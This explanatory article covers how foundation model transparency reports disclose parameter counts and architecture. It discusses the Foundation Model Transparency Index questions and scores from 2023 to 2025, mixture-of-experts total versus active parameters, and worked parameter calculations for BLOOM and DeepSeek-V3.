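# Disclosure of model size and architecture in foundation model transparency reports

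## What are model size, architecture and a transparency report?

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer builds for general use and others adapt to many particular tasks. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, which generate text, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2, which generates images. Building such a model takes immense amounts of data and computation, while adapting one takes far less. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) describes a market in which a small set of companies builds the most prominent models and thousands of companies and millions of consumers use them. Most of those users know only what the developer publishes about a model.

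A foundation model transparency report is a structured public document in which a developer answers a fixed list of questions about how it built a model, what the model is and how people use it. Two of the questions are about the model's size, usually its number of parameters, and its architecture, or design. Two very different models can have the same reported size, so these terms need to be used carefully.

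### Parameters, tokens and layers

Today's foundation models are neural networks, which are large collections of simple processing nodes arranged in layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes them on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and basic shapes and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Every connection between nodes has a strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model makes fewer mistakes. The weights and a second kind of number, called biases, are the model's parameters, which nobody sets by hand.

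A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are common sequences of characters, often a word or part of one. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as an example. The version in the guide has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in a table. The entries in that table are also parameters, called embedding parameters.

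A model's parameter count differs from its file size, which also depends on how many bits are used to store each parameter. At 32 bits per parameter, GPT-2's 124 million parameters take up about 500 megabytes. A developer can store each parameter with fewer bits, which is called quantization. At 8 bits, the file shrinks to a quarter of that size, but the model still has 124 million parameters. Training compute, rather than parameter count, measures the effort of training. It is the number of arithmetic operations used, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations), and it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model.

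Many developers build a new model by training an existing one further, so a report on the new model may have to explain what it inherited from the existing one, called the base model. Outsiders can count the parameters of an open-weight model themselves, because anyone may download them, but for a closed model they have to rely on the developer's figure or make an estimate.

Architecture covers the kinds of layers in a model, how many there are, how wide they are and how they connect. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which is distinguished by an "attention" mechanism that weighs which parts of the input matter most for interpreting the rest. Knowing that a model is a transformer is less informative than it used to be because, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, foundation models have moved away from the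 plain versions of the standard designs.

### Dense models and mixture-of-experts models

The mixture of experts is the most important of these departures for anyone reading a size figure. A transformer layer normally contains an attention part and a feed-forward network, a block of parameters that processes each token separately. Suppose a toy model has 6 million parameters in its feed-forward networks and 2 million everywhere else. If every token passes through all 8 million, the model is dense, and 8 million is the only size figure a reader needs.

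Now suppose the developer replaces the 6 million feed-forward parameters with four alternative sets of the same size, called "experts". A small additional part, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the two with the highest scores. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) illustrates this arrangement, with one token going to two of four experts. Leaving aside the router's few parameters, the toy model now stores 2 + (4 × 6) = 26 million parameters, its total parameters. It uses only 2 + (2 × 6) = 14 million of them on any one token, its active parameters. The next token may go to a different pair of experts, so the computer running the model needs access to all 26 million.

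In symbols, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the output of such a layer as

y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h),

where h is the list of numbers that stands for the token at that point, Eᵢ(h) is what expert i makes of it, and gᵢ(h) is the weight that the router attaches to that expert. The sum runs only over the k experts with the highest scores. A dense model has one feed-forward network in this place and no choice to make.

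A model's total and active parameter counts can differ widely. One experiment in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) compares a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, each with 1.01 billion total parameters. The dense model has 18 layers and uses all of its parameters on every token. The mixture-of-experts model has 9 layers that are half as wide, four of which contain 27 experts each, and it uses 302 million parameters per token. A report that gave only "1 billion parameters" would not distinguish the two models. The paper also cautions, about its own figures, that models with equal active counts can need different amounts of computation.

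Designers also choose how many experts to build, how many to use per token, and how wide to make each one compared with an ordinary feed-forward network. Each of these choices can change the active parameter count, so readers often need the architecture entry to understand the size entry.

### One network or several

Experts sit inside a model's layers and are trained together with the rest of the model. A component is a more separate, identifiable part with its own parameters, which a developer may have trained on its own or taken from someone else. For example, a chatbot might be a single network with 1.2 billion parameters, while a picture generator might have a text encoder with 200 million parameters, which turns the user's request into numbers, and an image decoder with 1 billion, which turns those numbers into a picture. Both systems have the same total, but the total doesn't show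 that the picture generator devotes only a sixth of its parameters to reading the request, which a user whose requests were misread would want to know.

The boundary between a model and the rest of a product is less obvious. Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software. ChatGPT therefore has no single size. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that definitions of a "model" were scarcer than definitions of a "system" and often merely derived from them. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other parts, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

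That distinction is workable for a size entry because it ties the parameter count to the model. Some components still complicate the count. A filter that blocks harmful requests belongs to the system, but it may itself be a neural network with millions of parameters. A developer can reasonably leave it out of the count or list it as a component, provided that the developer states which in the report.

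### Where transparency reports come from

Foundation model transparency reports take their name and format from earlier reports by technology companies. In 2010 Google published figures on government requests to remove content or hand over information. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) puts the total at more than 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions. Brazil made 398, covering over 19,000 items, and Google complied with 68 of them. LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter soon began publishing similar reports. Many more companies followed after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in 2013, and by 2021, 88 technology companies had published at least one report. Telecommunications companies also adopted the practice.

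Outside pressure was much of the reason companies published transparency reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, scored companies on their practices, and companies with high scores advertised them. But companies largely chose what to measure and how, which made their figures hard to compare, and they rarely gave outsiders enough access to check them. Reporting was also voluntary, so companies could stop. New reports from major platforms fell steeply after 2021, and X, formerly Twitter, stopped updating its transparency site.

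Companies disclosed more when somebody else set the questions. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on their content moderation staff by language. X's report under that law showed at most two moderators whose primary language was Dutch, at most two for Bulgarian, and more than 2,000 for English.

AI researchers developed data sheets to describe datasets and model cards to describe models. Both consist of a developer's answers to a list of questions. The questions for a data sheet, for instance, include why the dataset exists, who created it and who paid for it. Most of the questions are open-ended, and developers have answered them selectively. Bommasani and colleagues point to the model card for Llama 2, which has most of the headings from the original model card proposal but leaves several detailed questions unanswered.

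Their 2024 proposal joins the two traditions. It applies the recurring public report of the social media companies to foundation models, with narrower questions than those of a model card, and it rests on six design principles:

- Centralization: readers can find the information in one predictable place.
- Structure: the developer answers specific queries under set headings.
- Contextualization: the developer explains its answers well enough for readers of differing expertise to interpret them.
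- Independent specification: someone other than the developer decides what the report has to include.
- Standardization: all developers answer the same questions in the same form, so that outsiders can compare and combine the answers.
- Methodology: the developer states how it arrived at each figure.

The better social media reports already offered centralization, structure and contextualization, but they generally lacked independent specification, standardization and methodology. These three matter most for model size. Without independent specification, a developer that prefers not to give a parameter count can leave the subject out. Readers also can't tell whether "26 million" means total or active parameters unless the report states its methodology.

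In their proposal, Bommasani and colleagues accept that a company may withhold information because of cost, legal liability or competition. They ask it to keep the entry in the report, mark the information as unavailable and, where possible, give the reason. They assembled an example report from the disclosures of nine developers, but a real one would cover a single developer and a single model or family of models.

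### The Index

The questions in the proposal come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index), which scores developers on 100 points of disclosure. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton created it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists a five-member advisory board that includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The questions cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Two researchers score each answer independently, settle their disagreements, and let the company contest the result before publication.

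The researchers have changed how they collect answers with each edition. In 2023 the team searched the internet for what ten companies had already made public, which was laborious and risked missing things. For the 2024 edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 questions but asked developers to submit reports, which could include information that was not yet public. They contacted 19 developers, and 14 took part.

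The 2025 edition mixed the two methods and replaced or revised most of the questions; only nine stayed the same. The team contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public material, with the help of an AI agent that searched the same sources. Wan and colleagues found that, on average per company, the agent found additional information on 13 questions and missed what the human team had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so people checked all of its findings. The mixture of methods affects how one reads the results, because a company that wrote its own report could disclose something new or clear up an ambiguity from the start, while the first draft on a company that did not submit a report could draw only on public material.

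### System cards and documents for regulators

Developers of closed models often publish a system card when they release a product. A system card resembles a model card but is longer, typically with much material on safety testing, and it can contain every fact requested in a transparency report. Bommasani and colleagues accepted system cards as central documentation for the 2023 Index. Unlike a transparency report, which follows questions set by someone else, a system card covers what the developer chooses, so if the parameter count is left out, there is no blank entry to show that it is missing.

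Documents for regulators have a different audience from transparency reports. Bommasani and colleagues compared six government policies in early 2024, and only the US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to disclose information solely to the government. Under such a rule, a regulator may learn a model's size without customers or independent researchers learning it.

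Disclosure can also be partial. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which concerns models that companies run in-house, recommends some combination of high-level public disclosure, redacted public reports and secure audits like those in other industries. With redaction, a developer could give a regulator the exact parameter count and publish the same report with that figure blacked out.

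## What should a report disclose, and who discloses it?

A developer reporting a model's size has to decide which parts to count and how precisely to state the result. The 2023 edition of the Index covered both in three of its 100 questions, and Bommasani and colleagues adopted the same questions for the transparency reports they proposed in 2024. The Index team rewrote the questions for 2025, which made them stricter about architecture but made the scores for size harder to interpret.

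### The 2023 questions

Each question in the Index has a short definition and a longer note on what the scorers accept. These are the three from 2023 that deal with a model's parts, size and design:

| Subject | Question | What earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Components | "Are all components of the model disclosed?" | Naming the distinct and identifiable parts of the model |
| Size | "For all components of the model, is the associated model size disclosed?" | A figure in appropriate units, generally "the number of model parameters, broken down by named component", to one significant figure |
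| Architecture | "Is the model architecture disclosed?" | Any clear description of the model's overall structure, even an incomplete one |

The note on components gives the example of a text-to-image model, which could have a text encoder and an image encoder that the developer may have trained separately. Its other example is a retrieval-augmented model, which looks up documents before it answers and could have a separate retriever module. Developers could divide their models differently, because the researchers recognized that companies use different terms for the parts.

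The example for size is "500 billion parameters for text encoder, 20 billion parameters for image encoder", so the size question builds on the components question. The picture generator from the previous section has 200 million parameters in its text encoder and 1 billion in its image decoder. Its developer would need to publish both figures, not just the total of 1.2 billion, because the note requires a figure for each part. Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion 2 also has several parts, did not get the size point in 2023.

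One significant figure is a loose requirement. A developer could report a model of 176 billion parameters as "200 billion", and a reader would know only that the true count lay between 150 and 250 billion, a range whose upper end is two-thirds larger than its lower end. Rounding is less of a problem for a figure such as "900 billion", which covers only 850 to 950 billion. The team set the same precision for training compute, hardware and energy use, so the low bar was a general policy. Rounding also lets a cautious developer reveal less about a model's design than an exact count would.

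The note on size does not mention active parameters. Experts are not named components, so a breakdown by component does not reveal them. For the toy mixture-of-experts model from the previous section, "the number of model parameters" most naturally means the total of 26 million, but the note does not require the developer to say whether it reported that figure or the active count of 14 million. After rounding, the entry could be "30 million" or "10 million".

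For architecture, the scorers looked for a description of how the components fit together and how data moves through the model during training or use. They accepted incomplete descriptions, so a developer could earn the point with a phrase such as "decoder-only transformer". A decoder-only model generates text by predicting each token from the ones before it, without a separate encoder to read the input. Most leading language models are decoder-only transformers, so disclosing this reveals little.

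### What a completed entry looks like

For their example report, Bommasani and colleagues took the 82 questions on which at least one developer had scored in 2023. For each, they chose a developer whose practice set a good example, while trying to include a range of companies. The entries for components, size and architecture come from two open-weight language models: Llama 2, from Meta, and BLOOMZ, from the company Hugging Face and the research collaboration BigScience.

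The components entry for Llama 2 describes the model as a single component based on the transformer architecture, so readers know that the parameter count doesn't leave out another part of the model. Bommasani and colleagues noted that for many entries in their example report, they could not tell whether the developer had given a partial or a complete answer. Stating that there is only one component removes that doubt for the size entry.

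The example for size is BLOOMZ, a dense model with 176 billion parameters, including 3.6 billion embedding parameters. The entry goes beyond the 2023 requirement. It gives the total to three significant figures, where one would be enough. It also describes the model as dense, which means there is no separate count of active parameters to report. Finally, it lists the embedding parameters separately. They make up about 2% of the total, an amount too small to notice in a total rounded to one significant figure.

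The architecture entry is the least detailed of the three. It describes BLOOMZ as a decoder-only transformer but doesn't give the number of layers or their width. That was enough to earn the point in 2023, but an engineer could not rebuild the model from it. Bommasani and colleagues warned developers not to treat the examples as the upper limit of transparency.

A developer could combine the strengths of these entries in a few lines. For the toy mixture-of-experts model, the report might read: "The model has one component, a decoder-only transformer. It has 26 million parameters in total, of which each token uses 14 million. It has four experts, two of which are chosen for each token. The count excludes the router." The developer already knows all of these facts, which a reader would otherwise have to guess.

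Bommasani and colleagues want the report to appear on every channel that distributes the model. Meta, for example, distributes Llama 2 through its own page on the code-hosting site GitHub, but also through Microsoft Azure, Hugging Face and other platforms, and someone who gets the model from Azure may never visit Meta's website. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that governments consider collecting all developers' reports in a single database. A researcher could then sort models by size without first searching for dozens of separate documents.

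### Entries that a developer leaves blank

Bommasani and colleagues advise keeping a withheld entry in the report and explaining why it is withheld, which is especially useful for model size. If a long document on a chatbot contains no parameter count, a reader can't tell whether the company refused to give the number, forgot it or put it in another document. If the report includes the line "Model size: not disclosed, for competitive reasons", readers know the company withheld the number deliberately, critics can examine its reason, and researchers who compare many reports can count the refusals.

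Their example of good practice in withholding information is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The company openly stated there that it would not disclose details such as the model's size and training data, citing competition and safety.

Wan and colleagues found that by 2025 more companies acknowledged or justified gaps where they had previously written nothing. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information for 33 of the 100 questions, and Google acknowledged this for 30. Anthropic answered 27 questions with the same sentence, which described the information as proprietary and cited competitive advantage and intellectual property.

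Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals. When asked about training compute, it wrote that FLOP figures, "along with parameters, could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". Google's concern is therefore with the combination of several figures, so a reader can ask whether a rounded parameter count alone would do the same harm. Anthropic's standard sentence gives readers no basis for such a question, because it applies equally to a rough size figure and a detailed training recipe.

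None of these explanations earns a point on its own, though the 2025 rules give credit for some explained gaps. A developer can score by stating that another party, such as a cloud provider, holds the information, and the team generally accepts a contract that forbids disclosure as a reason. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the published record of IBM's answers and scores, shows that IBM earned the point on government contracts by explaining that it could not share customers' details without their consent. But the wording of the size question has no such exception, and few developers would need one, since anyone who trains a model from scratch knows how many parameters it has.

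A company that marks its size entry "withheld" and explains why gets the same zero as a company that omits the entry. This is consistent for an index that measures how much information reaches the public, but the score gives developers no reason to follow the 2024 advice. Anyone who wants to know how a company handles its refusals to disclose has to read the written answers.

### The 2025 questions

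For 2025 the team merged five of the old questions into one on "basic model properties". Two of the five covered input and output modality, the kinds of content, such as text or images, that a model takes in and produces. The other three covered components, size and architecture, and their notes carried over almost unchanged, with the same unit, precision and breakdown by named component. The team also added questions on architectural details, the models from which a developer built the new one, and quantization.

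| 2025 question | What earns the point | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model properties: "Are all basic model properties disclosed?" | Input modality, output modality, components, size and architecture, with none missing | Text in and text out; a decoder-only model; 70 billion parameters; a transformer |
| Deeper model properties: "Is a detailed description of the model architecture disclosed?" | Enough detail for an outsider to implement the model in full; public code or a configuration file is sufficient | A link to a configuration file for a public training library |
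| Model dependencies: "Is the model(s) the model is derived from disclosed?" | The models from which the developer derived this one and the method it used, or a statement that there are none | A fine-tuned version of "Camel-70B" |
| Quantization | The precision at which each of the five main distribution channels supplies the model | 16 bits on all channels |

Answering the question on deeper properties closes the gap in the BLOOMZ example. A configuration file lists the choices that define a network, such as the number of layers, their width and the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With these choices and the code that uses them, an engineer can build an untrained copy of the model and count its parameters. A developer that answers this question therefore also discloses the model's size, even if it doesn't state the number.

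Model dependencies matter for size because they show where the parameters came from. In the sample answer, a developer has fine-tuned Camel-70B, meaning it has trained that existing model further. Fine-tuning usually leaves the parameter count unchanged, so readers can use the base model's name to check the 70 billion given in the answer on basic properties. The name is a less reliable check after distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, because the two can have very different sizes. The 2023 edition's question about dependencies concerned things like external search engines and tools. A developer that started from scratch can earn the new point by saying so, as IBM did.

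The quantization question belongs to a separate group, on how developers release their models. For example, one service might run a model at 16 bits per parameter and another might run it at 4 bits. A customer who found that one performed worse would need to know the quantization to look for the cause.

Wan and colleagues say the general aim of the revision was to set a higher standard. Under the old questions, companies had earned points for answers of little use, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation". In 2025, a broad answer could still fail on other subjects. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records OpenAI's answer to the first question, on how it acquired the training data for its o3 model. The scorers gave no point for that answer, which quoted a sentence from OpenAI's system card listing public information, material from partners, and contributions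 from users and human trainers.

### What one missing item costs

The 2025 rules award a single point for basic properties, on the condition that "all model properties should be disclosed". A developer that publishes everything except the parameter count therefore doesn't earn the point. Under the 2023 rules, the same disclosure would have earned four of the five points for modality, components, size and architecture.

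One argument for merging the five questions is that it freed four of the Index's 100 questions for subjects the public knows less about. Another is that it keeps a developer from looking fairly open about its model by answering only the easiest questions. Under the old rules, a company could earn two points by stating that its model read and wrote text.

But the merged score doesn't show which item is missing. Wan and colleagues list the input and output modalities of a model from each of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition. Google's Gemini 2.5, for example, accepts text, images, audio and video and produces text, yet Google scored zero on basic properties. That zero doesn't mean that Google disclosed nothing basic about Gemini.

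The merger also weakens the incentive for partial disclosure. Under the 2023 rules, a company that withheld its parameter count could still earn separate points for describing the architecture and listing the components, but now it can't earn a point for either.

Disclosure of model size also can't be compared directly between the 2023 and 2025 editions. The 2023 edition has a separate result for size, while the 2025 edition scores size as part of basic properties. A company could have published its parameter count in 2025 and still lost the point because its list of components was incomplete, so the number of companies that scored on basic properties is only a minimum for the number that disclosed size.

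### IBM's answer as a test of the questions

IBM scored 95 out of 100 in 2025, the highest total in the history of the Index, so its answers are a good guide to what the questions draw out of a willing developer. According to Stanford CRFM, IBM gave these basic properties for two generations of its Granite language models:

| | Granite 3 | Granite 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Text | Text |
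| Size | 2B and 8B parameters | 7B-A1B and 30B-A6B parameters |
| Architecture | Decoder-only dense transformer | Mixture of experts that combines transformer layers with layers of another type, called Mamba-2 |

In the Granite 4 sizes, the first number is the total parameter count and the number after the "A" is the active count. The larger model stores 30 billion parameters and uses 6 billion on each token. The question did not require IBM to give the active counts. IBM was following a naming convention common among developers of mixture-of-experts models, and a developer that didn't follow it could have written "30B" and received the same score.

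IBM's entry for components is weaker. It describes a decoder-only model that IBM trained with self-supervised learning, followed by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Apart from "decoder-only", that is a list of training stages, and the reader does not learn whether the model has one part or several. The scorers accepted it, probably because the Index team's sample answer makes the same mistake in nearly the same words. Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples. Llama 2's entry in the 2024 example report would have been a better pattern to follow, because it states plainly that the model is a single component.

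The sample answer for size is also less informative than the 2024 one. It gives only "70B parameters", whereas the BLOOMZ entry included an embedding figure and said whether the model was dense. Since developers copy the samples, a fuller one would probably improve size entries more than another sentence in the notes would.

IBM's report also shows why a size entry needs to name the exact version. The answers on training time and energy are about Granite 3.0 8B, while the answer on running speed is about Granite 3.1 8B. The Granite 4.0 models are called "Tiny" and "Small" in the hardware answer but are identified only by their parameter counts in the size answer. Readers have to match these labels before they can relate a model's size to the resources that went into it.

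IBM linked to its training code and to configuration files in a widely used open-source library. The scorers accepted the configuration files as enough for an outsider to reproduce the architecture.

### Which developers scored

In 2023, three of the ten developers earned the point for components, two for size and five for architecture. Hugging Face must have been one of the two that scored on size, because Bommasani and colleagues took their sample entries only from developers that had the point. Three of the ten (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) had an open-weight flagship model. Stability AI did not earn the size point, even though anyone could have downloaded Stable Diffusion 2 and counted its parameters.

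The 2024 edition used the same questions, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Most of the new information was about subjects other than model size and architecture. Wan and colleagues say it mainly concerned the human labor behind training data, training compute, and the rules for using the models.

For 2025, Wan and colleagues report each company's score on a group of four questions about the model itself. Three are the questions on basic properties, deeper properties and dependencies, and the fourth is on the time and computation the model needs for a specified task. They report that five companies scored on deeper properties, seven on dependencies, and only IBM and Writer (which builds models for businesses) on the specified task.

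The remaining results follow by arithmetic. Only seven companies scored any points in the group, so all seven must have the point for dependencies. This is Anthropic's only point. The 13 companies earned 20 points in total, and the three questions with known totals account for 14. The other six points are for basic properties and must belong to the six scoring companies besides Anthropic.

| Company | Flagship model's weights | Basic properties | Deeper properties | Dependencies | Specified task |
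|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writer | Closed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Closed | No | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | Closed | No | No | No | No |

Six companies in the 2025 Index fully disclosed the basic properties of their models. They included all five developers of open-weight models but only one of the eight developers of closed models, Writer. A size entry matters most for closed models, which outsiders cannot download.

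Supporters of disclosure can point out that Writer published the size and architecture of Palmyra X5, kept the weights private, and still sells the model. A frontier developer can reply that rivals would gain more from the details of a leading model than from those of Palmyra X5. The Index results can't settle this disagreement, because no closed frontier developer has disclosed its model's size and architecture.

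Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Only Meta, which had released the weights of its flagship model, Llama 4, scored on basic properties. Because the five had similar total scores, Wan and colleagues considered whether the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, but they knew of no evidence that it does.

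Many of the developers with no points in the group do publish a model card or a technical report, but Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally lack the essential facts about the model. They tend to list, at most, the input and output modalities.

The scorers probably did not overlook documents that would have changed the zeros. The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, and the companies' responses to their first results raised the average total by almost ten points. Amazon, Google and OpenAI also wrote their own reports, so they could have supplied a parameter count. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit reports but still earned points on basic properties from what they had already made public. For these questions, whether a company released its weights mattered far more than whether it took part.

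The same decision can account for changes over time. In 2024 Mistral answered the question on open weights with Mistral 7B, an open-weight model whose name contains its approximate parameter count. In 2025 its flagship was Medium 3, a closed model with no number of parameters in its name, and Mistral scored no points in the group. AI21 Labs moved in the opposite direction, from a closed flagship in 2023 to an open one in 2025, when it scored on three of the four questions. Neither change necessarily reflects a new attitude toward reporting itself.

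Wan and colleagues suggest that companies whose customers are mainly businesses disclose more because those customers take on some of a model's risks and ask for more information. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs fit this explanation, but Amazon, which the study also classes as serving businesses, scored zero in the group.

The 2025 results cover the models that each company regarded as its flagship in May of that year, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The Index has no 2025 score for several well-known developers, including some that publish the size of their models elsewhere. According to Wan and colleagues, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere were among those that declined to take part, and Stability AI did not reply. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit a business with corporate customers, and another that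 its team was too busy.

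## How are parameters counted?

The BLOOMZ entry in the example report gives 176 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are embedding parameters. A reader can reproduce both figures from the model's width, number of layers and vocabulary size. The calculation for newer designs requires a few more details. Developers also differ on which parameters to include, so two careful developers could publish different counts for the same network.

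### The count for a standard transformer

Let d be the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Let L be the number of layers and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Almost all of a transformer's parameters are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix that turns a list of d numbers into another of the same length has d rows and d columns, so it has d² parameters.

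The attention part of each layer has four of these matrices. Three of them compute a query, a key and a value for every token. The model compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens to decide how much of their values to use. The fourth matrix converts the result back into the form the next step uses. Attention therefore has 4d² parameters per layer. Designers usually split attention into several "heads" that work in parallel, but this doesn't affect the count. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) shows that each of A heads has matrices of size d × d/A, so A of those matrices contain d² parameters in total.

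The feed-forward network has two matrices. The first expands the list from d numbers to 4d, and the second shrinks it back to d. Each has 4d² parameters, which makes 8d² per layer. Attention has 4d², so a whole layer has 12d².

The embedding table holds one list of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, or Vd parameters. The full count is therefore approximately

N ≈ 12Ld² + Vd.

The first term comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study of how performance improves with size. The term omits small items such as biases. It doubles when the number of layers doubles but quadruples when the width doubles, so the number of layers alone is a poor guide to size.

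### The calculation for BLOOM

BLOOMZ is a further-trained version of BLOOM and has the same architecture. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, gives a width of 14,336 and 70 layers. The vocabulary takes a little more care. The paper lists 250,680 tokens and mentions 200 reserved ones. It also requires the size of the vocabulary to be divisible by 128, which is true of the sum, 250,880, but not of 250,680. With the larger number, the calculation is:

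| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 × 70 × 14,336² | 172,637,552,640 |
| Embedding table | 250,880 × 14,336 | 3,596,615,680 |
| Sum | | 176,234,168,320 |

BLOOM's model card, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists 176,247,271,424 parameters in total, including 3,596,615,680 embedding parameters. The calculated embedding count matches exactly, and the formula gives a total that is 13,103,104 lower, a difference of less than 0.01%.

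The missing parameters are the small items that Kaplan and colleagues left out. Each layer has 9d biases and 4d parameters for normalization, which keeps the numbers passing through the network in a manageable range. BLOOM also normalizes once after the embedding table and once at the end, which adds 4d. The total is (13 × 70 + 4) × 14,336 = 13,103,104, so the calculation accounts for every parameter in the model.

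### Counting a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts model needs two sums, one for everything it stores and one for what a single token uses. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives both for a design in which each token goes to one of E experts per layer:

total = 2Vd + (4 + 9E)Ld²

active = 2Vd + 13Ld²

Each expert in this design has 9d² parameters instead of the standard 8d². With eight experts, the layers store 76Ld² parameters and use 13Ld² of them for each token. The embedding term is 2Vd because a second table of the same size, at the output, converts the model's final list of numbers into a score for each possible next token.

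DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a larger example. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) gives 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. The model departs from the standard design. It compresses the keys and values in its attention layers, its first three layers are dense, and each of the other 58 has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts the router selects. The formulas above don't fit it, but a reader can still find out where its parameters are.

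On the day the files appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the model had 256 experts and used eight per token. Let S be the number of parameters that every token uses, and let e be the size of one expert, added up over the 58 layers that have them. Then, in billions,

S + 256e = 671

S + 8e = 37.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 248e = 634, so e is about 2.56 billion and S about 16.5 billion. The selectable experts hold roughly 654 billion parameters, 97% of the model, and each token uses about 20 billion of those. Dividing e by 58 gives about 44 million parameters for one expert in one layer. Readers can therefore calculate how a model's parameters are split between selectable experts and everything else if a report gives the total, the active count, the number of experts and the number chosen.

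### Memory and work per token

Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs. DeepSeek-V3 stores most of its parameters at one byte (8 bits) each, so its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes. Processing text takes some additional memory. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 1.1 gigabytes for the largest Gemma 4 model at 32,000 tokens.

The number of active parameters determines most of the arithmetic a model does per token. Each active parameter in a matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so Kaplan and colleagues estimate about two operations per parameter. By this estimate, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, and BLOOM, a dense model, needs about 350 billion. DeepSeek-V3 therefore does about a fifth of the work per token, although it stores almost four times as many parameters. A customer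 choosing hardware would rank the two models in the opposite order from a customer comparing running costs.

The estimate leaves out the computation used to compare a token with the ones before it, which involves no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues put this at about 2 × L × d operations for each token of context. At BLOOM's full context of 2,048 tokens, that is 4 billion operations, about 1% of the total. A model of the same shape with a context of 131,072 tokens would need 263 billion, about three-quarters as many as for the parameters. Developers of long-context models reduce this computation in various ways, but the active parameter count is still a poorer guide to total computation for long texts than for short ones.

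### Embedding parameters

Parameter counts most often differ in whether they include the embedding table. Kaplan and colleagues excluded it because the relation between size and performance was much cleaner without it. Looking up a token's row also takes almost no arithmetic, however large the table is. But the table occupies memory, and training sets its values like those of any other parameter.

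Leaving out embedding parameters reduces BLOOM's count by 2%. It reduces the counts of BLOOM's smaller versions far more, because they have the same large vocabulary, which the team chose to serve many languages. The model card for BigScience's *bloom 1b1* lists 1,065,314,304 parameters, of which 385,351,680 are embedding parameters, so the model has 1.1 billion parameters with embeddings and 0.7 billion without them.

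Whether embeddings are counted can also change scientific conclusions. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, who excluded embeddings, advised using most of any extra computation for larger models instead of more data. Two years later, a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, which counted embeddings, recommended increasing model size and data about equally. The smallest models in such studies have most of their parameters in the embedding table. One of Kaplan and colleagues' models, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in its embedding table.

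*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) showed mathematically that a researcher who studies small models and leaves embeddings out of the parameter count would get a result close to Kaplan's even if Chinchilla's were correct. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tested the effect on two-layer transformers. As computation increased, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate when embeddings were counted. When embeddings were left out, the exponent for model size was almost twice the exponent for data.

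*Predictable Scale* (2025) fitted scaling laws with and without embedding parameters. It found that the two versions did about equally well for models close in size to those used for fitting, but that the version without embeddings predicted larger models better. Researchers who study scaling therefore have a reason to leave embeddings out of the count, while people who have to fit a model into memory need them included. A report can serve both groups by giving the embedding count separately, as the BLOOM card does.

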